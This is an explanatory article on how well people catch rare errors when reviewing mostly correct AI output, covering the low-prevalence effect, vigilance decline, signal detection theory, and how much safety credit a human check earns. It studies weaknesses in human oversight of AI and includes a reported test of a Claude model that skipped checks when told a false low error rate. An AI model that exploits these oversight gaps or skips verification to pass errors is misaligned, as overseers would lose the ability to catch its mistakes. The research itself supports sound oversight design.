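# Human review of mostly correct AI output: missed rare errors, fading vigilance and what credit a reviewer deserves

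## Rare errors, long sessions and the credit given to a reviewer

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. The output may be a draft letter, a change to a program, a summary of a medical record or a decision on a payment. This safeguard is only as good as the person's ability to notice wrong outputs. Psychologists have studied similar abilities since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in baggage screeners and radiologists. Two of their findings bear directly on AI review. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and in many experiments they also detect a smaller share as a session goes on.

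Both conditions hold for someone who spends all day checking a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company reviews 400 AI-written claim decisions a day, and one in a thousand is wrong. Over a year of 250 working days, the clerk sees 100,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong. If the errors fall at random, the clerk meets one every two and a half days on average and none on about two days in three. This example is invented, but reliance on human checking is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems, across 26 domains, relied primarily on human evaluation.

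### Counting what the reviewer catches

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain a target or an error. For the clerk it is 0.1%, which is low even for medical screening. Wolfe (2016) reports in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that three or four of every thousand women screened in North America have breast cancer.

Each of the clerk's decisions has one of four outcomes. The counts below are invented, but they describe a reasonably careful person.

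| | Output is wrong (100) | Output is right (99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 70 hits | 500 false alarms |
| Reviewer approves | 30 misses | 99,400 correct rejections |

The term "correct rejection" is awkward here because it refers to outputs that the clerk rightly approves. It comes from experiments in which people looked for a signal and correctly rejected the idea that one was there. The miss rate is the share of errors that the reviewer fails to report, in this case 30 out of 100, or 30%.

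The careful clerk's overall accuracy is 99.47%. A reviewer who approved everything unread would score higher, at 99.9%, by being right about all 99,900 correct outputs and wrong about only the 100 bad ones, but would catch no errors. So when errors are rare, accuracy is nearly useless as a measure of review, and so is a high rate of agreement between reviewer and machine. The table also gives an idea of what the work is like for the clerk, who objects about twice a day and is right in only one objection out of eight.

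### Sensitivity and criterion

A miss rate of 30% can have more than one cause. The standard tool for telling these causes apart is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to it.

In the usual figure for it, a horizontal line represents how suspicious an output looks to the reviewer, from not at all on the left to glaring on the right. Above it are two bell-shaped humps of equal width, the left one for correct outputs and the right one for wrong outputs. The humps overlap because some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. A vertical line crosses the figure at some point, and the reviewer objects to every output to the right of it. The part of the right hump that lies to the left of the vertical line represents misses, and the part of the left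 hump that lies to the right of it represents false alarms.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two humps, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, whatever the reviewer's leaning towards yes or no. The criterion is the position of the vertical line: how much evidence the reviewer requires before objecting. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

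d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and c is zero when the line stands midway between the peaks and positive when the reviewer needs stronger evidence than that to call something an error. The clerk has H = 0.70 and F = 0.005, which gives a d′ of about 3.1 and a c of about 1.0, so the clerk distinguishes errors from correct output well but is markedly reluctant to object.

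If the clerk moved the line back to the midpoint and changed nothing else, hits would rise from 70 to about 94, and false alarms would rise from 500 to about 6,050, or from two a day to 24. Most of the clerk's misses therefore result from where the line is set. The line might understandably drift to the right in an office where every objection takes up half an hour of somebody's time.

The hit rate alone is not enough to tell whether a reviewer's criterion or sensitivity has changed. A reviewer might start the morning with the criterion at the midpoint and a 94% hit rate, then fall to 70% by the afternoon. If only the criterion has moved, the false alarm rate has dropped from 6% to 0.5%. If the reviewer has lost sensitivity and the criterion is still midway between the two distributions, the false alarm rate has risen to 30%. Skinner and Giesbrecht complain that much research on long watches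 reports only detection rates, or uses tasks with so few false alarms that the two explanations look the same, since a rate already near zero has no room to fall. Records of AI review could easily have the same defect if they log caught errors but not mistaken objections.

The term "sensitivity" can also mislead, because in medical papers it usually means the hit rate, as Wolfe points out. A screening programme with a "sensitivity" of 80% has a miss rate of 20%, but d′ can't be inferred from that figure.

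### Rarity and time on task

The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the share of targets people miss when targets become rare, even though the targets themselves are unchanged. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, changing prevalence alone has raised miss rates in experiments from 10% to 30–40% and sometimes higher. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where about half the items contained a target and one where few did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on the paper's scale, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true average may be somewhat lower, but it would have to be much lower for the effect to be unimportant. People also tend to stop searching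 sooner when targets are rare, which theorists describe as a lower quitting threshold.

The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as time on a task increases. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of it in 1948. His observers watched a clock-like dial for an occasional double step of the hand. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that their performance had clearly worsened after the first half hour. Some later tasks produce a decline within three minutes.

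Prevalence is a property of the work being checked, whereas time on task varies within a session. The clerk, who has learned over months that errors are rare, is already subject to the low-prevalence effect at nine on Monday, before the vigilance decrement has begun. A colleague checking a poor system that is wrong half the time would face only the decrement by late afternoon. A shorter shift might help the colleague a good deal, but it is much less obvious that it would help the clerk.

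Studies nevertheless routinely combine rare targets with long sessions, partly for practical reasons. Vigilance experiments nearly always use rare targets, because keeping watch means waiting for something rare. Prevalence experiments need long runs of items to collect even a handful of rare targets. Wolfe describes an experiment in which the low-prevalence condition was also the longer one, because observers did 2,000 trials at 2% prevalence, which yields 40 targets, and only a few hundred trials at 50%.

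The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement may also share causes. Klein and Feltmate review one explanation of the decrement, called probability matching. Observers start with too high an estimate of how often targets occur, learn the true rate during the session, and report fewer targets until their reporting rate matches it. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, part of what looks like fading attention is the low-prevalence effect developing as observers learn how rare targets are. A reviewer who already knows how rare errors are would then miss more of them at the start but decline less over the session.

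Mind wandering is another possible reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. Both groups did 1,420 trials, but the rare-target group still missed more. After a quarter of the trials, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Once they took the answers into account, prevalence did little to help predict who would miss a target. The title is stronger than the analysis supports, because the competing statistical models were often close and the researchers conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well.

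Other experiments support that caution. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes studies that mixed a common target and a rare one in the same session. Observers generally missed the rare target more often, even though overall prevalence, and presumably their alertness, stayed constant. A loss of vigilance therefore cannot fully explain why people miss rare targets.

A few researchers have varied rarity and time together. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger, which happened on anywhere from 2% to 36% of trials. Klein and Feltmate report that hits and false alarms both rose with the frequency of targets and tended to fall with time, while sensitivity held steady, and that the criterion became a little stricter over the session, more so when targets were rare. *Target Probability,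 Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from 56 people who watched a stream of images for ones that stayed on the screen slightly too long. At 10%, 15% and 20% prevalence, detection and sensitivity both fell over time and the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity was also higher when targets were more common, which does not fit the pooled result of Caruso and colleagues. The study tested a narrow range of prevalence and used fleeting signals, so it is hard to know how much weight it deserves for AI review. An insurance decision, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, and Wolfe treats this as a real difference between screening and the classic vigilance task.

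### From miss rate to credit

Engineers who assess hazardous plants call a number like the clerk's miss rate a human error probability, or HEP. It is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task, which for a reviewer means passing an error that is present. Nuclear power regulators expect an analyst to justify the figure. Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety argument attributes to a human action. A reviewer with an HEP of 0.1 stops nine errors in ten, so the argument can take credit for a tenfold reduction. With an HEP of 0.3, the reduction is only a little over threefold.

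The basic formula is short:

rate of errors that escape = rate of AI errors × probability that the reviewer misses one

or E = p × m. For the clerk, 0.001 × 0.3 gives 0.0003, or 30 wrong decisions a year that go out with a human approval on them.

The formula is mathematically correct, provided that m is the miss probability under the conditions in which p holds. But people usually take m from one setting and p from another, then multiply them as if the reviewer's performance did not depend on how often the AI is wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the American food-assistance programme, does this in a mild form. It varies the chance that the AI flags a detectable error from 60% to 100% while holding human success at correcting flagged errors at 80%, then varies the human figure while holding the AI's fixed. The assumption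 may do little harm there, because four in five flags are real in every scenario, so the prevalence of errors among flagged cases never changes. The clerk's situation is different because every improvement in the AI makes errors rarer in the work the clerk reviews.

Suppose the insurer tests its reviewers while the AI is wrong once in a hundred decisions and finds that they miss 10% of the errors, which means 100 escapes per 100,000 decisions. The company then installs a better model, wrong once in a thousand. If m stayed at 10%, escapes would fall to 10, but if the low-prevalence effect raises m to 30%, they fall only to 30. Customers are still better off than before, and in this example they could not end up worse off, because even a reviewer who missed every error would let through no more than the original 100. But a safety argument that carried over the old HEP would give the reviewers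 too much credit and understate escapes by a factor of three, just when the AI's own record looked most reassuring. The formula can be written more fully as E = p × m(p, t), where t is time on task, but m(p, t) is hard to determine when p is very small.

A reviewer's miss rate is hard to measure directly because misses leave no trace at the reviewer's desk. Wolfe makes the same point about the patient with a missed cancer, who may leave the clinic and never come back to the researcher's notice. Even if someone rechecked a full year of the clerk's decisions, all 100,000 of them, and found exactly 30 misses among 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 22% to 40%. Laboratory results only partly fill the gap. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected lie between 2% and 5%, and relatively few are below 1%, so an estimate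 for one error in a thousand requires extrapolating well beyond the range of most of the experiments.

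## Theories of why rare errors are missed and attention fades

To estimate how often people miss a one-in-a-thousand error from experiments at 2% prevalence, we need a theory of why people miss rare things. Psychologists have several. They disagree about whether someone who passes rare errors is failing at the job or doing it sensibly under the wrong incentives, which matters for how we judge the clerk at the insurance company.

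### The best place for the criterion

Signal detection theory includes a rule for where a reviewer should put the criterion. Let x be how suspicious an output looks, in standard deviations to the right of the midpoint between the two humps. At that point the hump for wrong outputs is e^(d′x) times as high as the hump for correct ones, so the output's appearance multiplies the odds that it is wrong by e^(d′x). Before the reviewer looked, those odds were p/(1 − p). To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should object whenever the new odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The value of x at which the two are equal is the best criterion:

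c = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5, the rule gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion c | Errors missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 2% | 1 | 1.56 | 62% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.76 | 93% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 49 | 0 | 11% | 11% |

The reviewer's eyesight and attention are the same in every row. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, missing 62% of the errors at 2% prevalence is the right policy. Among 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, this reviewer makes about 15 mistakes, 12 of them misses. Moving the criterion back to the midpoint would cut the misses to two but add about 100 false alarms.

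Few people who employ a reviewer think a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At 2% prevalence there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm cancels the effect of rarity and brings c back to zero. At 0.1% a miss would have to be 999 times as bad. The clerk, with a d′ of 3.1 and a c of 1.0, behaves like an ideal observer who thinks one miss is as bad as about 42 false alarms. If each objection takes half an hour of somebody's time, 42 of them take 21 hours. If a wrong claim decision does more harm than losing that time, the clerk passes too much, but the fault lies in the clerk's incentives. A needless objection annoys a colleague the same afternoon, while the clerk may never hear about a missed error.

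*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect, which is some evidence that payoffs matter in this way. The rule also assumes that the reviewer knows p, but people usually have to learn it. That may be why, in several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the criterion shifted only when people received feedback.

### When to stop looking

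The ideal observer judges how suspicious each output is as a whole. But a person checking a suitcase or a ten-page draft has to go through its parts and decide when to stop. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposes a model of this process, now known as the multiple-decision model.

*Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, a tutorial review, describes the model as breaking a search into a series of two-way choices. Attention tends to go to objects that resemble the target. The searcher considers whether each object is the target and answers "present" if the evidence exceeds a criterion. Otherwise, the searcher moves on to another object, or answers "absent" if the search has reached the quitting threshold.

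Rarity makes people apply a stricter criterion to each object and lowers their quitting threshold, so they stop searching sooner. When half the bags contain a weapon, someone who stops early will soon miss some, and will look longer if anyone points this out. When 98 bags in 100 are harmless, "nothing here" is nearly always right, however briefly the person looked.

Wolfe and Van Wert considered a simpler explanation, that people who keep answering "absent" get into a rhythm and press the key too fast. They tested it by putting targets in 98% of simulated bags. The "present" answers, now common, did not speed up, but the rare "absent" answers became much slower and false alarms rose. In another experiment, they varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" followed the wave with some delay, while d′ and the time to answer "present"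 did not. The delay is a concern for AI review because, if an AI system suddenly got worse, its reviewer might keep checking for a while as if it were still good.

On this model, a reviewer can miss an error by never examining it or by examining it without recognising it. Suppose a draft contains 20 factual claims, one of them wrong, and the reviewer checks 12 chosen at random and recognises 90% of the errors examined. The chance of catching the error is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Better training in recognising errors could raise that to 60% at most. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study at 10% prevalence in which the person had never inspected the target in 76% of misses.

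But Becker and colleagues doubt that early quitting explains those misses. They had people look for a T or an L among similar shapes that drifted continuously across the screen for 24 minutes. The task had no separate displays and no "absent" key, so people had no search to quit early. If early quitting were the main cause, the low-prevalence effect should have shrunk, but it was about as large as with still displays. They propose instead that searchers examine an item only if it looks enough like a target to pass an activation threshold, and that this threshold rises when targets are rare.

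The distinction could matter a good deal for AI output. A reviewer who quits early leaves the end of a draft unread, while one with a high activation threshold may skim every line but examine only what looks odd. Errors in fluent text often don't look odd, so this second reviewer may miss them.

### Why detection falls during a session

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek's *Advances in vigilance research* (2026) still treats the cause of the vigilance decrement as an open question, more than 75 years after Norman Mackworth's clock experiments.

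The most popular theory is resource depletion, which holds that keeping watch is hard work and drains a limited capacity for processing information faster than the person can restore it. Grier et al. (2003) point out that people who do such tasks report a high workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, even though they mostly sit still. Depletion theory predicts that sensitivity falls over a session and falls most when the task is demanding. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2019) see support for it in a meta-analysis in which losses of sensitivity grew with task difficulty. Critics say the resource is ill defined, and *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model".

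Underload theories, by contrast, hold that attention fades because the work is too dull. In one version, resource control theory, capacity stays constant but more and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. If people disengage completely for short periods, they will miss obvious targets as well as subtle ones, and hits and false alarms will decline together. Klein and Feltmate recount Mackworth's finding that a telephone call in the middle of the watch could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A phone call could easily bring back a wandering mind, but it is hard to see how it would restore depleted capacity.

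Expectancy theories, such as probability matching, attribute the decline to observers learning how rare targets are, so they predict a stricter criterion with no loss of sensitivity. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) extend the multiple-decision model by suggesting that time on task, like rarity, lowers the quitting threshold and makes the criterion stricter. This would fit the finding that mammogram readers speed up during a session.

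### The dispute over sensitivity

Depletion theory holds only if sensitivity falls over time, and researchers have disagreed about whether it does since they first measured it. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers adopted a stricter criterion but lost no sensitivity (d′). The same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that occasionally paused, reported a clear loss. Klein and Feltmate describe the later research. In the 1970s Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found losses in most of them, including many that did not combine fast events with comparison from memory. The average effect size was 0.71.

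That average is weak evidence about reviewing documents. Checking an AI draft against a source on the same screen most resembles a task with slow events, symbolic material and everything needed for the comparison in view. Only one of the 138 conditions fit that description, and its effect size was zero. Three more were slow and symbolic but relied on memory, and their effect sizes averaged 0.78.

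Some of the losses in sensitivity may also be artefacts of false alarm rates close to zero, as Thomson and colleagues argued. Suppose an observer has a constant true d′ of 3.5 but raises the criterion from 0.75 to 1.25. Hits fall from 84% to 69%. False alarms fall from 0.6% to 0.1%, but with only 100 non-targets in each half of the session, the most likely count is zero in both halves. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a rate of zero, analysts commonly substitute a small value such as 0.5%, the same in both halves. The calculated d′ then drops from about 3.6 to 3.1, although sensitivity has not changed.

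To get round the problem, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals and included names of other creatures as lures, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the four-legged animals and the lures, the criterion became stricter and sensitivity held. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had serious theoretical and methodological problems. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think it doesn't justify rejecting every reported loss of sensitivity.

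A newer method varies how obvious the targets are and plots the share that people report at each level, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve because people miss even obvious targets, and guessing raises the bottom. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) introduced the method to vigilance research. Its data from 99 young adults showed a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity.

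The loss-of-sensitivity explanation has not held up well. A commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to data from 553 people and favoured the two causes in its title. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached much the same result in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people on a fast, noisy task meant to provoke a loss of sensitivity. It found decisive evidence against such a loss and traced an earlier positive result to a wrongly specified model. Much of this evidence comes from McCarley, Yamani and their collaborators, so it is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

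McCarley's group has since turned the same ideas into a computational model and tried it on a task closer to office work. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, asked people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, four three-digit readings appeared, and people pressed a key if the readings as a group seemed high enough to mean malicious activity, as they did on 20% of trials. The model assumes that on each trial a person is either attending or not:

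P(report) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − k) / s) + L × g

Here L is the lapse rate, x is the average of the readings, k is the person's cutoff, s is the random error in the person's estimate of the average, and g is the chance that someone who is not attending presses the key anyway. The function Φ converts standard deviations into a proportion.

Between the first and last four minutes, the estimated lapse rate among the 180 people analysed rose from 5% to 7%, and g fell from 70% to 56%. At these rates, people would fail to report even an unmistakable signal about 1.5% of the time at first and 3% at the end. But s also fell, which means that people got better at the arithmetic, and the cutoff hardly moved. The hit rate dropped by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The value of g is strange, since few would expect daydreamers to press a key 70% of the time, and "lapse" in this model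 may cover careless responding as well as wandering thoughts. Twelve minutes is also short compared with a working day. Still, the experiment gives no reason to assume that a steep decline found with flickering lights will also occur in a task that depends on judgement.

### Checking as a cost

The effort a person puts in may also be a choice, though all these theories treat it as a matter of capacity or habit. Jerison and Pickett emphasised in 1963 that observers decide whether to attend to the display, and *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes people as weighing the time they save by ending a search against the risk of missing the target. If checking takes effort and the drafts are seldom wrong, a sensible person will check less as the drafts improve.

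Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out for AI drafts. A draft contains a defect with probability p, and a worker who looks steadily takes T minutes on average to find one that is there. The chance of not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/T). Repairing a defect costs R minutes, and letting it escape costs D minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while it saves more than a minute of expected later cost, so the worker plans to stop when the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered defect has fallen to

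p* = T / (D − R)

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula. It affects only how long the worker needs to get down to p*, which is T × ln(p/p*) minutes. With Lijo's example values of T = 5, R = 10 and D = 600, p* is about 0.85%, and the model gives the following:

| AI error rate | Minutes of checking | Miss rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 4% | 0.85% |
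| 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |

Until the AI is good enough to need no checking, improving it speeds up the work but doesn't change how many errors escape review. The miss rate therefore rises steadily as errors become rarer, even for a perfectly rational reviewer who never tires.

Lijo draws four predictions from the model. Checking time should fall linearly with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in that rate saves the same number of minutes. Escaped errors should stay level as the AI improves, provided the worker knows the true error rate and still has reason to check. Making drafts easier to verify, for instance by attaching sources, should reduce escaped errors, while greater accuracy should mainly save time. People who overrate the AI should work faster and let more errors through. In the example, someone who believes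 the error rate is a tenth of its true value would save about 12 minutes per draft on checking but lose 33.5 minutes overall once later losses are counted.

The logarithmic rule and the constant escape rate depend on the assumed curve for how detection grows with time. Both fail under other plausible curves, though too much trust still never improves the work. A more serious problem is that the worker in the model counts all the harm from an escaped error, and Lijo notes that the harm often falls on somebody else. If the clerk bore only a tenth of the 600-minute loss, p* would rise to 10%, and the clerk would have no personal reason to check an AI that was wrong less often than that.

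Lijo tested parts of the theory only on AI reviewers and says that the results aren't direct evidence about people. A Claude model reviewed nine figures in short financial briefs. The costs were written into its instructions, so the test can't show how much a bored human reviewer dislikes checking. The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but it nearly always looked up either everything or nothing. When it was told that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it was told the true rate.

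### Observations that would separate the accounts

Mistaken objections are the easiest evidence to collect, but they would not always identify the cause. If the clerk caught fewer errors and also made fewer mistaken objections during the afternoon, the cause could be a stricter criterion for objecting, less checking or a wandering mind.

Seeding the decisions a clerk reviews with known mistakes, some subtle and some glaring, could show whether misses come from a stricter criterion for flagging errors or from lapses in attention. If the criterion rose by half a standard deviation, the miss rate for subtle errors (2.5 standard deviations from the average correct output) might go from 11% to 23%, while the rate for glaring errors (4.5 standard deviations away) would stay well below 1%. If the clerk instead stopped attending 5% of the time and approved whatever came up, they would miss about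 5% of the glaring errors.

A record of what the clerk opened would help to separate poor judgement from an incomplete search. A clerk who opened the policy document, read the relevant clause and still approved a wrong decision has a problem with criterion or sensitivity. One who never opened it may have quit early or judged the effort not worthwhile. To tell those apart, an employer could raise the penalty for misses while keeping the error rate the same. The ideal observer and Lijo's worker should both respond to the change, but someone with depleted resources should respond much less, if at all.

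Telling new reviewers the true error rate before they start would test the expectancy account. If the account is right, little of the decline should remain. A phone call halfway through the afternoon should help a clerk whose mind is wandering more than one who is exhausted. Lijo's model predicts that the clerk would catch more errors, even if they were as rare as before, if the insurer linked every figure in a decision to its source so that a check took seconds instead of minutes. The links would not help a clerk whose mind was wandering, because that clerk would not click on them.

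## Laboratory experiments on rare targets and long watches

Current research on the low-prevalence effect largely began in 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published *Rare items often missed in visual searches* in *Nature*. Volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered displays of objects, somewhat like airport X-ray images of bags. They took as long as they liked, answered "present" or "absent", and learned after each answer whether it was right. The tools were equally hard to see throughout, and only their frequency changed. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

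Wolfe's group later used simulated X-ray images of luggage, which were harder to search than the earlier object displays. Volunteers missed about 20% of the targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and about 40% when they appeared in 2%. The miss rate rose by roughly 20 percentage points in both experiments, but this was a fourfold increase for the object displays and a doubling for the luggage. A fourfold increase for the luggage would have meant missing about 80% of the targets.

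The effect occurs in many tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, mammogram abnormalities and skin lesions, among others. One of the tasks is finding a horizontal line among vertical ones, which people normally do at a glance, so the effect doesn't require a long or tiring search. It also occurs with moving scenes. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. The drivers' miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of the clips contained hazards as when 50% did. In a further experiment, the miss rate was higher at 1% than at 10%.

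### Slips of a fast "no"

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), argued that many misses are slips in which someone who has answered "absent" dozens of times in a row presses the same key again just as they notice the target. They had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. A tool was present in 50% of one set of 200 displays, 10% of another 200 and 2% of a set of 1,000. Ten of the participants could press an extra key to reverse the answer they had just given, and the other ten could not change an answer.

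| Prevalence | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with the key, before corrections | Missed, with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to fix misses, although nobody had told them they had missed anything. Those without the key slowed by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare tool, which also suggests that they had sometimes noticed the miss.

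So some of the misses were slips. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors at all when people can correct themselves, but their experiment was too small to establish this. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections. With ten people in the group and 20 tools each at the lowest prevalence, a statistical test could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size.

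Later work has mostly contradicted this result. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that two other experiments failed to reproduce it and that Mitroff himself later published evidence of the low-prevalence effect. Kosovicheva and colleagues let drivers change their answer after every clip, and the drivers still missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

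The pace of the work probably matters here. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. The insurance clerk, who makes 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, has 72 seconds for each and is unlikely to approve many by reflex. Someone who approves one-line permission requests from an AI agent every few seconds works much closer to the laboratory pace, so an undo button might help.

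The group without the key also provides a simple check on whether rarity moves the criterion. Their false alarm rates were 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06% as tools became rarer. Signal detection formulas applied to these rates and the misses in the table give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and then 1.4. The agreement in d′ is partly luck, because the lowest false alarm rate rests on about six mistaken key presses. An ideal observer with fixed penalties for misses and false alarms would have moved c by ln(49)/3.7, or about 1.05, between 50% and 2% prevalence. These people moved it slightly less, by about 0.8. They made this shift even though they had been told to resist automatic "absent" answers.

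### Differences between searchers

People vary widely around averages like these. Peltier and Becker had 141 students look for a T among similar-looking Ls. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 56% at 50% prevalence and 40% at 10%. Students who did well with common targets tended to do well with rare ones (a correlation of 0.67), and those who searched longer before answering "absent" did much better with rare ones (0.79). In an earlier experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

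Some of that spread is due to chance. Each student in Peltier and Becker's experiment saw only 27 targets at 10% prevalence, so someone with a true hit rate of 50% could easily score 40% or 60%. But much of the spread reflects real differences between students, since Peltier and Becker could predict more than half of the variation in rare-target performance from visual working memory, attentional control, a vigilance test, a personality score and performance with common targets. A company with one reviewer therefore can't assume that person will perform at the laboratory average.

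### The phone game

If one display in a thousand contained a target, a laboratory volunteer would have to search 20,000 displays to see 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), avoided this problem by analysing millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game whose players inspect luggage for forbidden items.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, with an adjusted R² of 0.92, so frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between items. On a logarithmic curve, each halving of frequency lowers detection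 by the same number of percentage points, so going from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers it as much as going from 2% to 1%. The curve must flatten at some point because detection cannot fall below 0%.

The 73% miss rate is hard to apply to the clerk, whose AI is wrong once in a thousand decisions. The figure of 0.15% describes how often a particular kind of forbidden item appeared in the game. Another 48 kinds turned up more often, so players met forbidden items far more frequently than that figure suggests, unlike someone who hardly ever finds anything. They may also have missed some of the rare items because they had scarcely seen them before and did not recognise them, rather than because they were reluctant to report them.

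Mitroff's explanation is that searchers give low priority to items they rarely see. He points out that mammography has the same structure, because cancer appears in about one case in a hundred and a given marker of it may be ten times rarer. AI output probably has this structure too. A clerk who catches a wrong date every week might still be likely to miss an invented policy clause that turns up once a year, and the overall error rate would not show this difference.

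### The pooled estimate

Caruso and colleagues found an average criterion shift of g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The shift is negative because people were stricter when targets were rare. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37).

The −1.80 is a Hedges' g, which expresses the shift in c relative to how much scores vary from person to person, not the change in c itself. If c had a standard deviation of 0.3 across people, a g of 1.80 would mean c moved by 0.54. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who started at the midpoint would then go from missing 11% of errors to missing 24%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same g would raise the miss rate to 36%. The pooled figure shows that the effect is large and consistent, but an analyst can't convert it into a miss rate without going back to the individual experiments.

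The experiments' results also vary a good deal. Caruso and colleagues calculate that a new study should find a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, so the shift would almost certainly go in the usual direction but might be tiny. They found two features that could explain the variation. Shifts were larger by 0.97 in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none, though the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. Shifts were also larger when the two conditions differed more in prevalence. The type of image, the time limit and whether the searchers were professionals made no reliable difference.

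The larger shifts in small studies can be a sign that weak results went unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies explain most of the pattern. They identified roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could get usable data for fewer than half, so it is unknown how the other 80 or so would change the average.

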